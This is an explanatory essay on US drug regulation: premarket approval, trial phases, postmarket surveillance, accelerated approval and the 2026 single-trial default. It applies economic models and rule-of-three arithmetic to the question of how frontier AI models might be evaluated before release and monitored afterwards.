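# Drug regulation's combination of premarket approval and postmarket surveillance as a model for frontier AI

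## How drug regulators approve a medicine and watch it afterwards

Drug regulation is the laws and practices governments use to decide which medicines companies may sell, for which uses and with which warnings. It combines premarket approval with postmarket surveillance. Premarket approval means that a company may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed required test results and approved the product. Postmarket surveillance is the collection and analysis of information about a product's effects once it is on sale. For medicines, specialists call this pharmacovigilance when it focuses mainly on harmful effects. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for both approval and surveillance.

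Regulators need both premarket approval and postmarket surveillance because they cannot learn everything about a medicine before it is sold. A medicine usually reaches the market after tests on hundreds or thousands of people, chosen by strict criteria and followed for a few years at most. Millions may then take it, including people who are older or sicker than the volunteers, use other drugs, or stay on it for decades. An agency that waited to learn how a medicine affects all of them would never approve anything. The law therefore requires some questions to be answered before approval, leaves others for afterwards, and gives the regulator powers to act if later evidence shows a problem. Since about 2023, legislators, company heads and researchers have been asking whether governments could divide questions about advanced AI in the same way.

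Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers already run evaluations on them before release, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A developer can later restrict or switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for certifying frontier models before deployment, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND among the public supporters of such a scheme. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew lessons for AI from the FDA in 2023. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the idea of an "FDA for AI", which they call approval regulation, meaning mandatory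 testing tied to a regulator's power to veto the next stage.

### From the laboratory to the label

The section of the U.S. Code headed *New drugs* prohibits anyone from introducing a new drug, such as a tablet for high blood pressure, into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. The drug's maker begins by testing it in cell cultures and animals, which takes between 2 and 6.5 years according to the Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*.

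The company then needs permission to test the tablet in people. This is the FDA's first chance to refuse, years before the company can apply to sell the drug. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes the procedure. The company submits its animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, trial plans and any results from earlier human research. FDA reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can place a "clinical hold" on the study if it would expose participants to unreasonable risk, if the investigators are unqualified, if the material for volunteers is misleading, or if the application contains too little information about the risks. Holds are rare. More often, the agency comments on the trial's design and lets the company go ahead. The company must report serious side effects to the FDA while the trial runs.

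The trials come in phases of growing size, with these typical dimensions:

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | What researchers want to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How the drug acts in the body, what dose people tolerate, acute side effects |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, more about side effects |
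| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps; most of the safety data |
| IV | Several thousand patients | Varies; begins after approval | Further effects once the drug is on the market |

The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs in phase I trials move on to phase II, and about a third of those in phase II move on to phase III.

Even phase III trials include far fewer people than will take the drug once it is on the market. For medicines that people will take for years to treat a condition that isn't life-threatening, a 1995 international guideline recommends testing the drug on about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 taking it for six months and 100 for a full year. Many companies exceed those numbers. But suppose a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one case among 1,500 users is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,500, or about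 14%. If two million people later take the drug, about 200 will suffer liver failure. A company would have to give the drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and a single case would be weak evidence that the drug caused it.

When the trials are over, the company submits the results in a marketing application. The FDA must find "substantial evidence" that the tablet works, which the law defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, says that an adequate investigation needs a suitable comparison group, a fair method of assigning patients to treatment (typically at random), measures against bias such as not telling patients or doctors who gets which treatment, a reliable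 measure of the outcome, and a sound analysis. These requirements are meant to separate the drug's effect from the placebo effect, biased observation, and changes in the disease that would have happened anyway.

A drug must be shown to work, but that alone is not enough for approval. Because all drugs have adverse effects, the FDA assesses safety by asking whether the benefits outweigh the risks when the drug is used as labelled. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit, so the FDA can approve a highly toxic drug for advanced cancer but would reject a much less toxic one for headaches. The label is therefore part of the decision. It states the drug's use and dose, who should avoid it, and which harms to watch for. The FDA has judged the drug only for that use, although doctors may lawfully prescribe it for other uses.

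### What the FDA can do after approval

Once the tablet is on sale, much of what the FDA learns about it comes from reports of adverse events, which are harmful events that follow use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. Doctors and patients may report these events, but the company is required to. Federal regulations give it 15 calendar days to report an event that is serious and not listed on the label. It sends the rest in periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years and annually after that. The reports are good for alerting the FDA to possible harms, but they can't show how often those harms occur, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported or how many people took the drug without trouble.

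If the evidence points to a serious risk, the FDA can order the company to run a further study or trial, provided that adverse-event reports and the agency's own monitoring of health records would not be enough to assess it. The FDA can also demand a change to the label. The company then has 30 days to submit new wording or argue against the change, after which the FDA can order the change. The most severe change is adding a boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning the FDA puts on a medicine's label.

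Some medicines stay on the market only because the FDA controls who gets them. Under a US program called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, the agency can require doctors and pharmacies to be certified, or patients to take a test before they receive the drug. Thalidomide, which caused thousands of birth defects around 1960, is sold today under such a program to treat a complication of leprosy and a bone marrow cancer. Women who could become pregnant must have regular pregnancy tests to get it.

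As a last resort, the FDA can revoke a drug's approval when new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or that proof of its effectiveness is lacking, but it must first give the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees the FDA, can suspend an approval immediately on finding an imminent hazard, as the Secretary did in 1977 with the diabetes drug phenformin. Usually neither step is needed because the company takes the drug off the market itself under pressure from the FDA. Patients need fresh supplies, so a drug soon goes out of use once its maker stops shipping it.

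### How Congress built the system

Congress added these powers piecemeal, often after people had died. The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, traces the sequence in a history of the agency. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 followed journalists' exposés of dangerous "patent medicines". It let government chemists police what labels said, but companies could still sell medicines without permission.

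In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve what remained. The agency's legal ground for seizing the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, was that it was misnamed, since an elixir should contain alcohol and this one had none. In response, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before sale. The requirement was weak, because a company could sell its drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, and it did not have to prove that the drug worked.

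Thalidomide prompted the next reform. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had declined to clear the drug, which other countries had already approved. The birth defects it caused abroad built support for a stronger agency. The 1962 amendments required clinical trials showing effectiveness as well as safety, gave the FDA 180 days for its review, and required companies to get the agency's explicit approval before selling a drug.

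Two later laws dealt with the speed of review and with what happens after sale. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA collect fees from companies to pay for reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which Congress passed after the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was withdrawn, gave the FDA its present powers to require safety studies, order label changes and restrict distribution. Before 2007, it mostly had to negotiate for these measures. The AI Now Institute considers the 2007 law's disclosure rules its most significant part. These rules require the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals and companies to share some of their data. The disclosure rules and the safety powers support each other, since outside researchers can look for harms in the data available to them.

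### Accelerated approval

The FDA also created accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were pressing for drugs that they might not live to see approved. Under this exception to the usual order, the FDA can approve a medicine for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, and the manufacturer must confirm the benefit later. A surrogate endpoint is a measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as survival.

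To get accelerated approval for a new cancer drug, for example, the company first discusses with the FDA which surrogate to use. *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* in the U.S. Code requires the surrogate to be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and the FDA takes into account how severe and how rare the disease is and whether other treatments exist. The company then shows in a trial that the drug shrinks tumours. This result must meet the standard of substantial evidence, but it does not establish that patients will live longer or better. The FDA approves the drug, patients begin to take it, and the company carries out a confirmatory trial to determine whether it helps them. The drug receives traditional approval if the trial succeeds, and the FDA can withdraw approval if it fails.

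The FDA also accepts surrogates outside this pathway, because it considers some of them validated and trusts them to predict benefit without a further trial. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, covered a study of cancer drugs for adults over two decades. Most of the approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to further uses based on surrogate endpoints.

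The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), another draft guidance, acknowledges that accelerated approval may expose patients to the risks of a drug that turns out to have no benefit. Doctors may also know less about rare or delayed harms, because the supporting trials tend to be smaller or shorter than usual. Some confirmatory trials have started late or stalled, partly because a company that is already selling the drug has less incentive to hurry. Recruitment is also difficult, because a patient who can get the drug on prescription has little reason to join a trial and risk a placebo.

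In December 2022 Congress responded with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which changed the terms:

- The FDA may require a confirmatory study to be under way before approval, or within a specified time after it.
- No later than the date of approval, the FDA must specify the conditions of the study, which may include enrolment targets, the protocol and milestones such as a target date for completion.
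- If the FDA requires no confirmatory study, it must publish its reasons.
- The company must report on the progress of the study about every 180 days.
- The FDA may withdraw approval by an expedited procedure if the company fails to conduct the study with due diligence, including by missing the conditions set at approval. It may do the same if the study fails to verify the benefit, if other evidence shows that the drug is not shown to be safe or effective, or if the company spreads false or misleading promotional material.

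Under the expedited procedure, the company is still entitled to notice, an explanation, a meeting with the Commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal. The public can comment, and the FDA must publish a response. The company can also ask for an advisory committee if none has yet considered the withdrawal.

The FDA has discretion over whether to require an early start. In its 2025 draft, it said it generally intends to require confirmatory trials to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It would count a trial as under way if enrolment has begun, the target completion date is consistent with diligent conduct of the trial, and the company's progress and plans give enough assurance that the trial will finish on time. Where keeping participants in the trial after approval looks especially hard, the FDA may require full enrolment beforehand. It expects to make exceptions for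 some very rare diseases, and for trials that must wait for an event such as an outbreak. Under a separate draft, reported by RAPS, the agency would not consider accelerated approval at all if an adequate trial of the clinical benefit were not feasible.

The European Union's counterpart to accelerated approval is the conditional marketing authorisation, which expires after one year unless renewed. The European Commission can grant one, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency, with less complete data than it normally requires. The medicine must meet an unmet medical need, its benefits must outweigh its risks, the company must be likely to supply the missing data, and the benefit of having the medicine now must exceed the risk from the gaps in the data. The company must apply for renewal every year, when the agency reviews the medicine and the company's progress with the studies it owes.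 Once the data are complete, the Commission can convert the authorisation into a standard one. An American accelerated approval, by contrast, continues until the company gives it up or the FDA acts to end it, so any delay keeps the product on sale.

### The move to a single trial in 2026

In February 2026, Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced that one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough for approval (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). The agency's public guide still gives the earlier default, which is that companies need adequate data from two large controlled trials before they apply. The change needed no new law because the statute has permitted approval on this basis since 1997. Unlike the confirmatory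 trial in accelerated approval, this confirmatory evidence supports the single trial at the time of the decision. It can come from the drug's mechanism, animal models, a related disease or other drugs of the same class.

Requiring a second trial keeps out nearly all the useless drugs that would pass a single one, but it also rejects some effective drugs and takes a good deal more time. Suppose that 1,000 drugs reach their final test and 100 of them work. A trial at the customary significance level passes 2.5% of the drugs that do nothing, and a well-sized one detects 90% of those that work. With one trial each, 90 effective drugs pass and so do about 22 useless ones, a fifth of all approvals. If each drug must succeed in two independent trials, 81 effective drugs pass and, on average, fewer than one useless one. If half of the candidates work to begin with, useless drugs make up less than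 3% of approvals after a single trial, and the case for a second is much weaker.

The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 takes account of this reasoning. If prior knowledge gives little reason to expect a drug to work, the FDA may want a stricter significance level than usual. It generally expects a company with one trial to offer either a highly persuasive result or strong confirmatory evidence. It also observes that two identical trials can share the same hidden flaw, so the arithmetic above somewhat overstates the value of a second trial. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads the draft as making one trial with supporting evidence the default.

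Approvals based on a single pivotal trial had been growing more common for years. More than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 came to market with just one, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. It found that the number of studies behind an approval fell steadily, and that from 2017 onwards the most common number was one. Kaplan worries about the strength of the evidence, though a count of studies cannot show whether worse drugs were approved. Makary and Prasad presented the new default alongside a plan to collect more data after approval, so regulators would learn some things about a drug after it goes on sale that they used to learn before.

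The agency has gone further for rare diseases. On 23 February 2026 it issued a draft "plausible mechanism" framework for individualised therapies (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). The framework covers genome-editing and RNA-based treatments for genetic conditions with a known biological cause, where there may be only a handful of patients to study. In October it announced a wider plan for more flexible reviews of rare-disease medicines (Jensen, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, 2026). Human testing may also start sooner. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) proposes a pilot programme in which companies would prepare their first human trials with qualified research institutions and submit the application in instalments.

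It is hard to judge how firmly the one-trial default will hold. It rests on a journal article and a draft guidance, neither of which binds the agency. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency's leaders developed and announced the change. Makary has since resigned. On 30 November 2026 the administration named Sara Brenner acting commissioner. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, cites some analysts who expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of the president's term.

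## What models of approval and withdrawal predict

A trial in which nobody suffers a particular harm limits how common that harm is likely to be, but does not rule it out. By the rule of three, if none of n independent patients suffers the harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n.

To derive the rule, suppose each patient suffers the harm with probability p. The chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

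If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, two million later users would have 2,000 cases. Only patients who took the drug count, so if half of the 3,000 had received a placebo, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 500. Even with all 3,000 on the drug, the trial would have about a 74% chance of missing a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000.

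Liver failure in a healthy adult stands out, but a drug that makes a common illness slightly more common can do more damage and attract less attention. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack each year without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.3%. In a one-year trial with 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, researchers would expect about 20 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group. Even if the drug had no effect, chance would produce a gap of five or more in about 40% of such trials. To have a 90% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level, the company would need about 26,500 patients in each group.

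If two million people take this drug for a year, it causes 6,000 extra heart attacks, raising the total from 20,000 to 26,000. Doctors have little reason to suspect the drug, because any of these patients might have had a heart attack anyway. A 1-in-10,000 risk of acute liver failure would cause only 200 cases among the same number of people, but those cases would be easier to notice. If acute liver failure normally strikes one person in a million each year, doctors would expect two cases among two million people. Even if they reported only a tenth of the 200 cases, 20 reports would be enough to raise suspicion. To find the extra heart attacks, researchers must compare users with similar people who do not take the drug, either in a large trial or in health records.

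### The same arithmetic for an AI model

For a frontier model, the gap between testing and use is much wider. If a developer tests a model on 100,000 prompts and finds no dangerous answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. Over a billion uses, that allows for up to 30,000 dangerous answers. If the true rate were one in a million, the model would have a 90% chance of passing the test and would fail about 1,000 times over those billion uses.

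These figures assume that the test prompts are independent draws from the prompts people will later use, which is unlikely. Some users deliberately look for failures, trying variations until one works and then sharing it. The failure rate on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how often these users will succeed. Test prompts also tend to resemble one another. If the developer generated the 100,000 prompts from 500 templates, and the model responds similarly to all prompts from the same template, the test contains closer to 500 independent observations. The bound then rises to about 3/500, or 0.6%.

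Users also share any flaw in the model. Patients differ in their genes, illnesses and other medicines, so a drug that injures one may not harm most of the others, but a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards will usually work for anyone who tries it. However, the developer can fix the flaw for everyone at once, unless the model is open-weight.

The rule of three also covers only harms that testers can recognise. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that drug regulators usually know what could go wrong and have well-understood probability models for it. Researchers have studied liver damage extensively, for example, because many drugs place heavy demands on the liver. Carpenter and Ezell see much deeper uncertainty about the harms of frontier AI.

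### When to stop testing

Longer tests reduce uncertainty but keep a useful product from people who need it. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled approval as a problem of deciding when to stop testing. A regulator watches trial results for a product that harms people at an unknown rate, which Carpenter calls its danger, and at each moment can approve the product or wait. Random variation obscures the danger, but the regulator updates its estimate by Bayes' rule and becomes more certain as the trial goes on. Approval benefits the regulator, and the benefit is larger when patients are numerous, are politically organised, or have few other treatments.

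The best policy is to approve once the estimated danger falls to a barrier:

barrier at time t = δA − W(t)

Here A is the benefit of approval and δ is the discount rate. Multiplying them gives a benefit per unit of time, which the regulator can compare with a rate of harm. W(t) is the value of waiting for more evidence. Under a simple cost-benefit test, a regulator would approve the product as soon as its estimated danger fell below δA. Carpenter's regulator waits longer because the next results might show that the product is more dangerous than it looks. As the uncertainty shrinks, W(t) falls towards zero.

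So in the model, very quick approvals are rare, and some products never win approval even though the regulator cannot reject them. Companies with many past submissions get faster approvals because the regulator knows them better and starts with less uncertainty. Even a company with a somewhat worse than average safety record can get faster approvals for this reason. Faster approvals for large companies are therefore weak evidence that those companies have captured the agency.

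The value of waiting is high in this model because Carpenter assumes that approval is irreversible. The regulator can learn about the danger only before approval, and a recall would not restore its reputation, because the public would conclude that it should never have approved the product. If the regulator could reverse an approval with little loss, W(t) would be smaller and it should approve sooner.

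### When the company knows more than the regulator

Evidence arrives on its own in Carpenter's model, but in practice the company decides which tests to run and when to apply, and it tends to know more about its product than the regulator does. Carpenter and Ting analysed this as a game in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). The company begins with a private estimate of whether its product is relatively strong or weak. It can run up to two tests, each with a monetary cost and a public result, and it can apply for approval or give up along the way. The regulator has a higher standard than the company. It would accept a strong product after one successful test but a weak one only after two.

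When a company applies after a single success, the regulator cannot tell whether its product is strong or weak. Approving all such applications would lead every company with a weak product and one lucky test to apply, while rejecting them all would turn away strong products. In one of the model's main equilibria, the regulator approves some of these applications but rejects enough that a company with a weak product does equally well by applying or by running another test. Some companies with weak products still apply, and the average quality of these applications is exactly the regulator's minimum. The regulator can keep out the worst products but not those just below its standard, and it also rejects some good ones.

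The model also predicts that, if large companies can test more cheaply, their bad products will be approved more often after short testing, and those of small companies more often after long testing. When tests are expensive, a company with a weak product is tempted to apply early rather than pay for another test. The regulator anticipates this and rejects more early applications, so it approves fewer bad products. After long testing, it approves more bad products when tests are expensive, because a company that has paid for them and still wants to apply looks confident. Carpenter and Ting found consistent support in FDA data for the prediction that errors decrease with company size under certain conditions, although the data were observational.

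These errors come from the company's private knowledge. A regulator that had the same knowledge and could run its own tests would not make them. The model also assumes that every test result is public, but Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies can sometimes see parts of the trial records that the regulator cannot. If a company could hide its failed tests, the regulator would find it even harder to tell strong products from weak ones.

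### Adding withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models learning both before and after a product goes on sale. The model summarizes the evidence as the probability that the product is good. Before sale, the company pays for tests that move this probability up or down. After sale, more evidence arrives at no direct cost, but a bad product harms people in the meantime.

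An ideal regulator approves a product once the probability that it is beneficial reaches a high threshold, and abandons it before approval if that probability falls to a low one. Once a product is on sale, the regulator withdraws it if the probability falls to a threshold between those two. A regulator can therefore be right to leave a drug on the market that it would not approve today. This is because it can learn more about an unapproved drug without exposing the public, whereas withdrawal permanently ends both the drug's benefits and the learning.

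The company in this model earns the same profit whether its product is good or bad. Left alone, it would sell at once and never withdraw. The government can require approval, order withdrawal, or impose liability, which makes the company pay for harm. The best combination depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company:

- If the company captures all of the benefit, full liability is enough, because the company then bears all the costs and receives all the gains.
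- If a small part goes to others, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal at their ideal thresholds. Some liability then discourages the company from spending too long testing poor prospects.
- If a large part goes to others, as with a vaccine that also protects people who do not take it, the company may give up testing too early. The government should then remove liability and make both approval and withdrawal more lenient than the ideal.

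Drugs fit this scheme imperfectly. Henry and colleagues place them among the products with large benefits to others, which should get lenient approval under the scheme, yet they describe premarket drug testing as long and stringent. They suggest that research subsidies reduce the need for leniency, and they identify weak supervision after approval as the lenient part of the system. The model also assumes that withdrawal costs nothing and takes effect immediately, and that the company cannot slow the arrival of evidence after sales begin.

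### When early approval beats waiting

A small example shows how much the speed and completeness of withdrawal matter. Suppose a drug will be in use for ten years. It has a 70% chance of working and doing 100 units of good per year, measured for instance in years of healthy life, and a 30% chance of doing 150 units of harm per year. A two-year trial will show which is true.

If the regulator waits for the trial, it will approve the drug only if it works, and patients will get eight years of benefit. The expected value is 0.7 × 8 × 100 = 560. If it approves the drug now and the trial runs while the drug is on sale, patients get ten years of benefit from a good drug or two years of harm from a bad one. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 × 100 − 0.3 × 2 × 150 = 610, so early approval is better. Each of the following changes, made on its own, reverses the result:

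| Change to the example | Approve now | Wait for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 610 | 560 |
| It takes four years to find the harm after approval | 520 | 560 |
| A fifth of use continues after withdrawal | 538 | 560 |
| The harm is 250 units per year | 550 | 560 |
| Withdrawal has no effect | 250 | 560 |

Approving early is better than waiting only if the regulator finds the harm within just over three years.

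If withdrawal has no effect, approving the drug now is worth 250 and never approving it is worth zero, so a regulator that asked only whether expected benefits exceeded expected harms would approve it. Waiting is worth 310 more because the regulator can still refuse the drug if it turns out to be bad. That option is valuable because the harm is irreversible, which is also why Carpenter's regulator holds out for more evidence.

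Some evidence appears only after an activity has begun, so a regulator cannot get it by waiting. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, studied this case when the activity is also hard to undo. They worked out when a regulator should commit in advance to not reconsidering its decision, and applied their analysis to company mergers.

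Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI. Economists often recommend taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. In the paper's model, such a tax falls short of the best outcome because people disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. The paper proposes that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, or sandbox. After a sandbox trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. In terms of the drug example, a sandbox reduces both the yearly harm and the yearly benefit while the evidence comes in.

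### Why companies delay confirmatory trials

In the example, the trial took two years whether or not the drug was on sale. But under accelerated approval, the company runs the confirmatory trial while it sells the drug, and it has good reason to take longer.

Suppose the company makes a profit of $200 million a year from the drug and gives the trial a 60% chance of success. If the trial succeeds, the company keeps selling the drug, so finishing in five years instead of two costs it little. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval and end the profits, so the delay is worth three more years of profit, or $600 million. The expected gain from delay is therefore 0.4 × $600 million = $240 million, and the company also gets to pay for the trial later. Companies gain the most from delay when their drugs are least likely to work.

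The company does have some reasons to hurry. Proof of benefit may persuade more doctors to prescribe the drug, and as Carpenter and Ezell observe, a company that will need approval for future products wants the regulator to think well of it. But in this example, higher sales alone would offset the gain from delay only if success raised the company's annual profit by about $133 million, or two-thirds.

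*Inducing compliance with postmarket studies for drugs under FDA's accelerated approval pathway* (Xu, Zhao and Petruzzi, 2021) analyses the problem as one of asymmetric information, because the company knows things that the FDA does not, and moral hazard, because the FDA cannot fully observe the company's effort. According to Healthcare Finance News, both make it hard to set and enforce a suitable deadline. A study covered by HCPLive concluded that companies face few consequences when their confirmatory trials are late.

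In the example, a fine would have to exceed $80 million for each year of delay to remove the expected gain. Since the 2022 reform, the FDA has also been able to require that the trial be under way before approval. This gives the company a strong incentive to start enrolling patients, because each year of delay before approval costs it $200 million in profit. After approval, the incentive to finish the trial is weak again unless the FDA is willing to withdraw the drug.

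### How strict the threshold should be

The usual statistical threshold gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates which threshold would minimise the expected harm to patients. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) sets out the method in detail.

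Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for nothing, while rejecting a good one leaves them with a disease it could have treated. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated both costs from a US study of the burden of disease, on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. The side effects of medical treatment came out at 0.07 per patient, pancreatic cancer at 0.71 and prostate cancer at 0.05. They also counted the harm done during a trial, when some participants take a useless drug or patients everywhere wait for a good one. They then found the trial size and threshold that minimised this sum:

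expected cost = P(useless) × P(approved if useless) × cost of side effects + P(works) × P(rejected if it works) × cost of disease + cost during the trial

For pancreatic cancer, Isakov and colleagues put the best statistical threshold at between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the customary level. Rejecting a good drug for this disease does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, the best threshold was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the customary level. In the 2015 version, other diseases fell in between, including cirrhosis of the liver at 16.6% and heart disease caused by high blood pressure at 8.1%. Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the published descriptions of the FDA's faster pathways to suggest that the agency adjusts its statistical threshold in this way. Accelerated approval instead relaxes the requirements for what a trial has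 to measure.

The case for such a lenient threshold depends heavily on how many candidate drugs work. The 2015 calculation assumes that half do. If only 100 out of 1,000 candidates work, a threshold of 27.8% would let through about 250 useless drugs along with 99 good ones. With this one-in-ten chance, the 2015 formula's best threshold for pancreatic cancer falls from 27.9% to about 4%. The calculation also leaves out withdrawal, so it assumes that a useless drug, once approved, harms the entire patient population. Prompt and reliable confirmatory trials would justify a looser threshold.

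In theory, faster detection, more complete withdrawal and a more severe disease all favour earlier approval. Theory alone cannot show whether the FDA approves drugs too early or too late, because that depends on how long harms take to emerge and how often confirmatory trials fail. Theorists may also expect too much of regulators. Henry and colleagues assume that the agency maximises social welfare, but they acknowledge that industry can capture agencies and that expertise is hard to build in fast-changing fields. The calculations also need an initial estimate of how likely a product is to be dangerous or useless. Regulators can base this estimate on thousands of earlier drugs when they assess a new one, but for a new frontier model they have only a few years of earlier models, which had different abilities.

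## How often harms are found after approval, and how late

Of the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 71 (32%) later needed a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety notice. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed the medicines until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. The group consisted of 183 conventional drugs and 39 biologics, which are medicines such as antibodies made in living cells. The researchers counted 123 safety events, made up of 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, which are FDA notices to the public about a newly recognised risk.

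Half of the affected medicines had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval. The researchers estimated that 30.8% of medicines had an event by the tenth year. According to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*, the same Yale group had earlier found that most pivotal trials, the main trials supporting an approval, involved fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. The three withdrawals were for harms that trials of this size tend to miss. The anti-inflammatory drug Bextra and the bowel drug Zelnorm raised the risk of cardiovascular disease, which is common anyway. The psoriasis drug Raptiva raised the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection.

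After adjusting for other characteristics, Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many safety events among medicines with accelerated approval as among the rest, although the 95% confidence interval was wide (1.15 to 4.21). The rate was 3.8 times as high for psychiatric medicines, and 1.9 times as high both for biologics and for medicines that the FDA approved just before its review deadline. Medicines approved in under 200 days, however, had fewer than half as many events as the others. The researchers suggested that this was because some applications contain clearer evidence of safety.

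### Later cohorts

In *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) extended the count to all 560 new medicines approved from 2001 to 2019 and followed them to the end of 2024. They found that 23.2% had at least one of the same three types of action. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that 14.5% had a new boxed warning, 13.8% had a safety communication and 1.4% left the market for safety reasons. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older cohort in which the chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal was 20% over 25 years.

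In their 2026 study, Doernberg and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the 2007 law, which let the FDA order safety studies and label changes, made a difference. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7% of the medicines approved before the law took effect and 14.4% of those approved after it. After the researchers adjusted for the type of medicine, the estimate instead suggested earlier action under the law, but chance could explain either result. The clearest difference was among the 91 medicines the FDA acted on within five years, for which the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The researchers think the law's deadlines for negotiating label changes may have helped, but they caution that their study was not designed to establish causes. The comparison also leaves out every medicine whose harms took longer than five years to find.

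Two studies of cancer drugs produced much higher figures, mainly because their counts were broader. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) included additions to the label's "warnings and precautions" section, which describes serious risks that do not necessarily require a boxed warning. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues, 2025) tracked the labels of drugs that act on particular molecules in cancer cells and had been on sale for at least ten years.

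| Study | Medicines | What counts | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 approved 2001–2010 | Withdrawals, boxed warnings, safety communications | 32.0% |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560 approved 2001–2019 | The same | 23.2% |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval 2011–2020 | The same, plus new warnings and precautions | 69.2% |
| Stefanovski and colleagues | 37 targeted cancer drugs approved 1997–2013 | New warnings and precautions | 95% |

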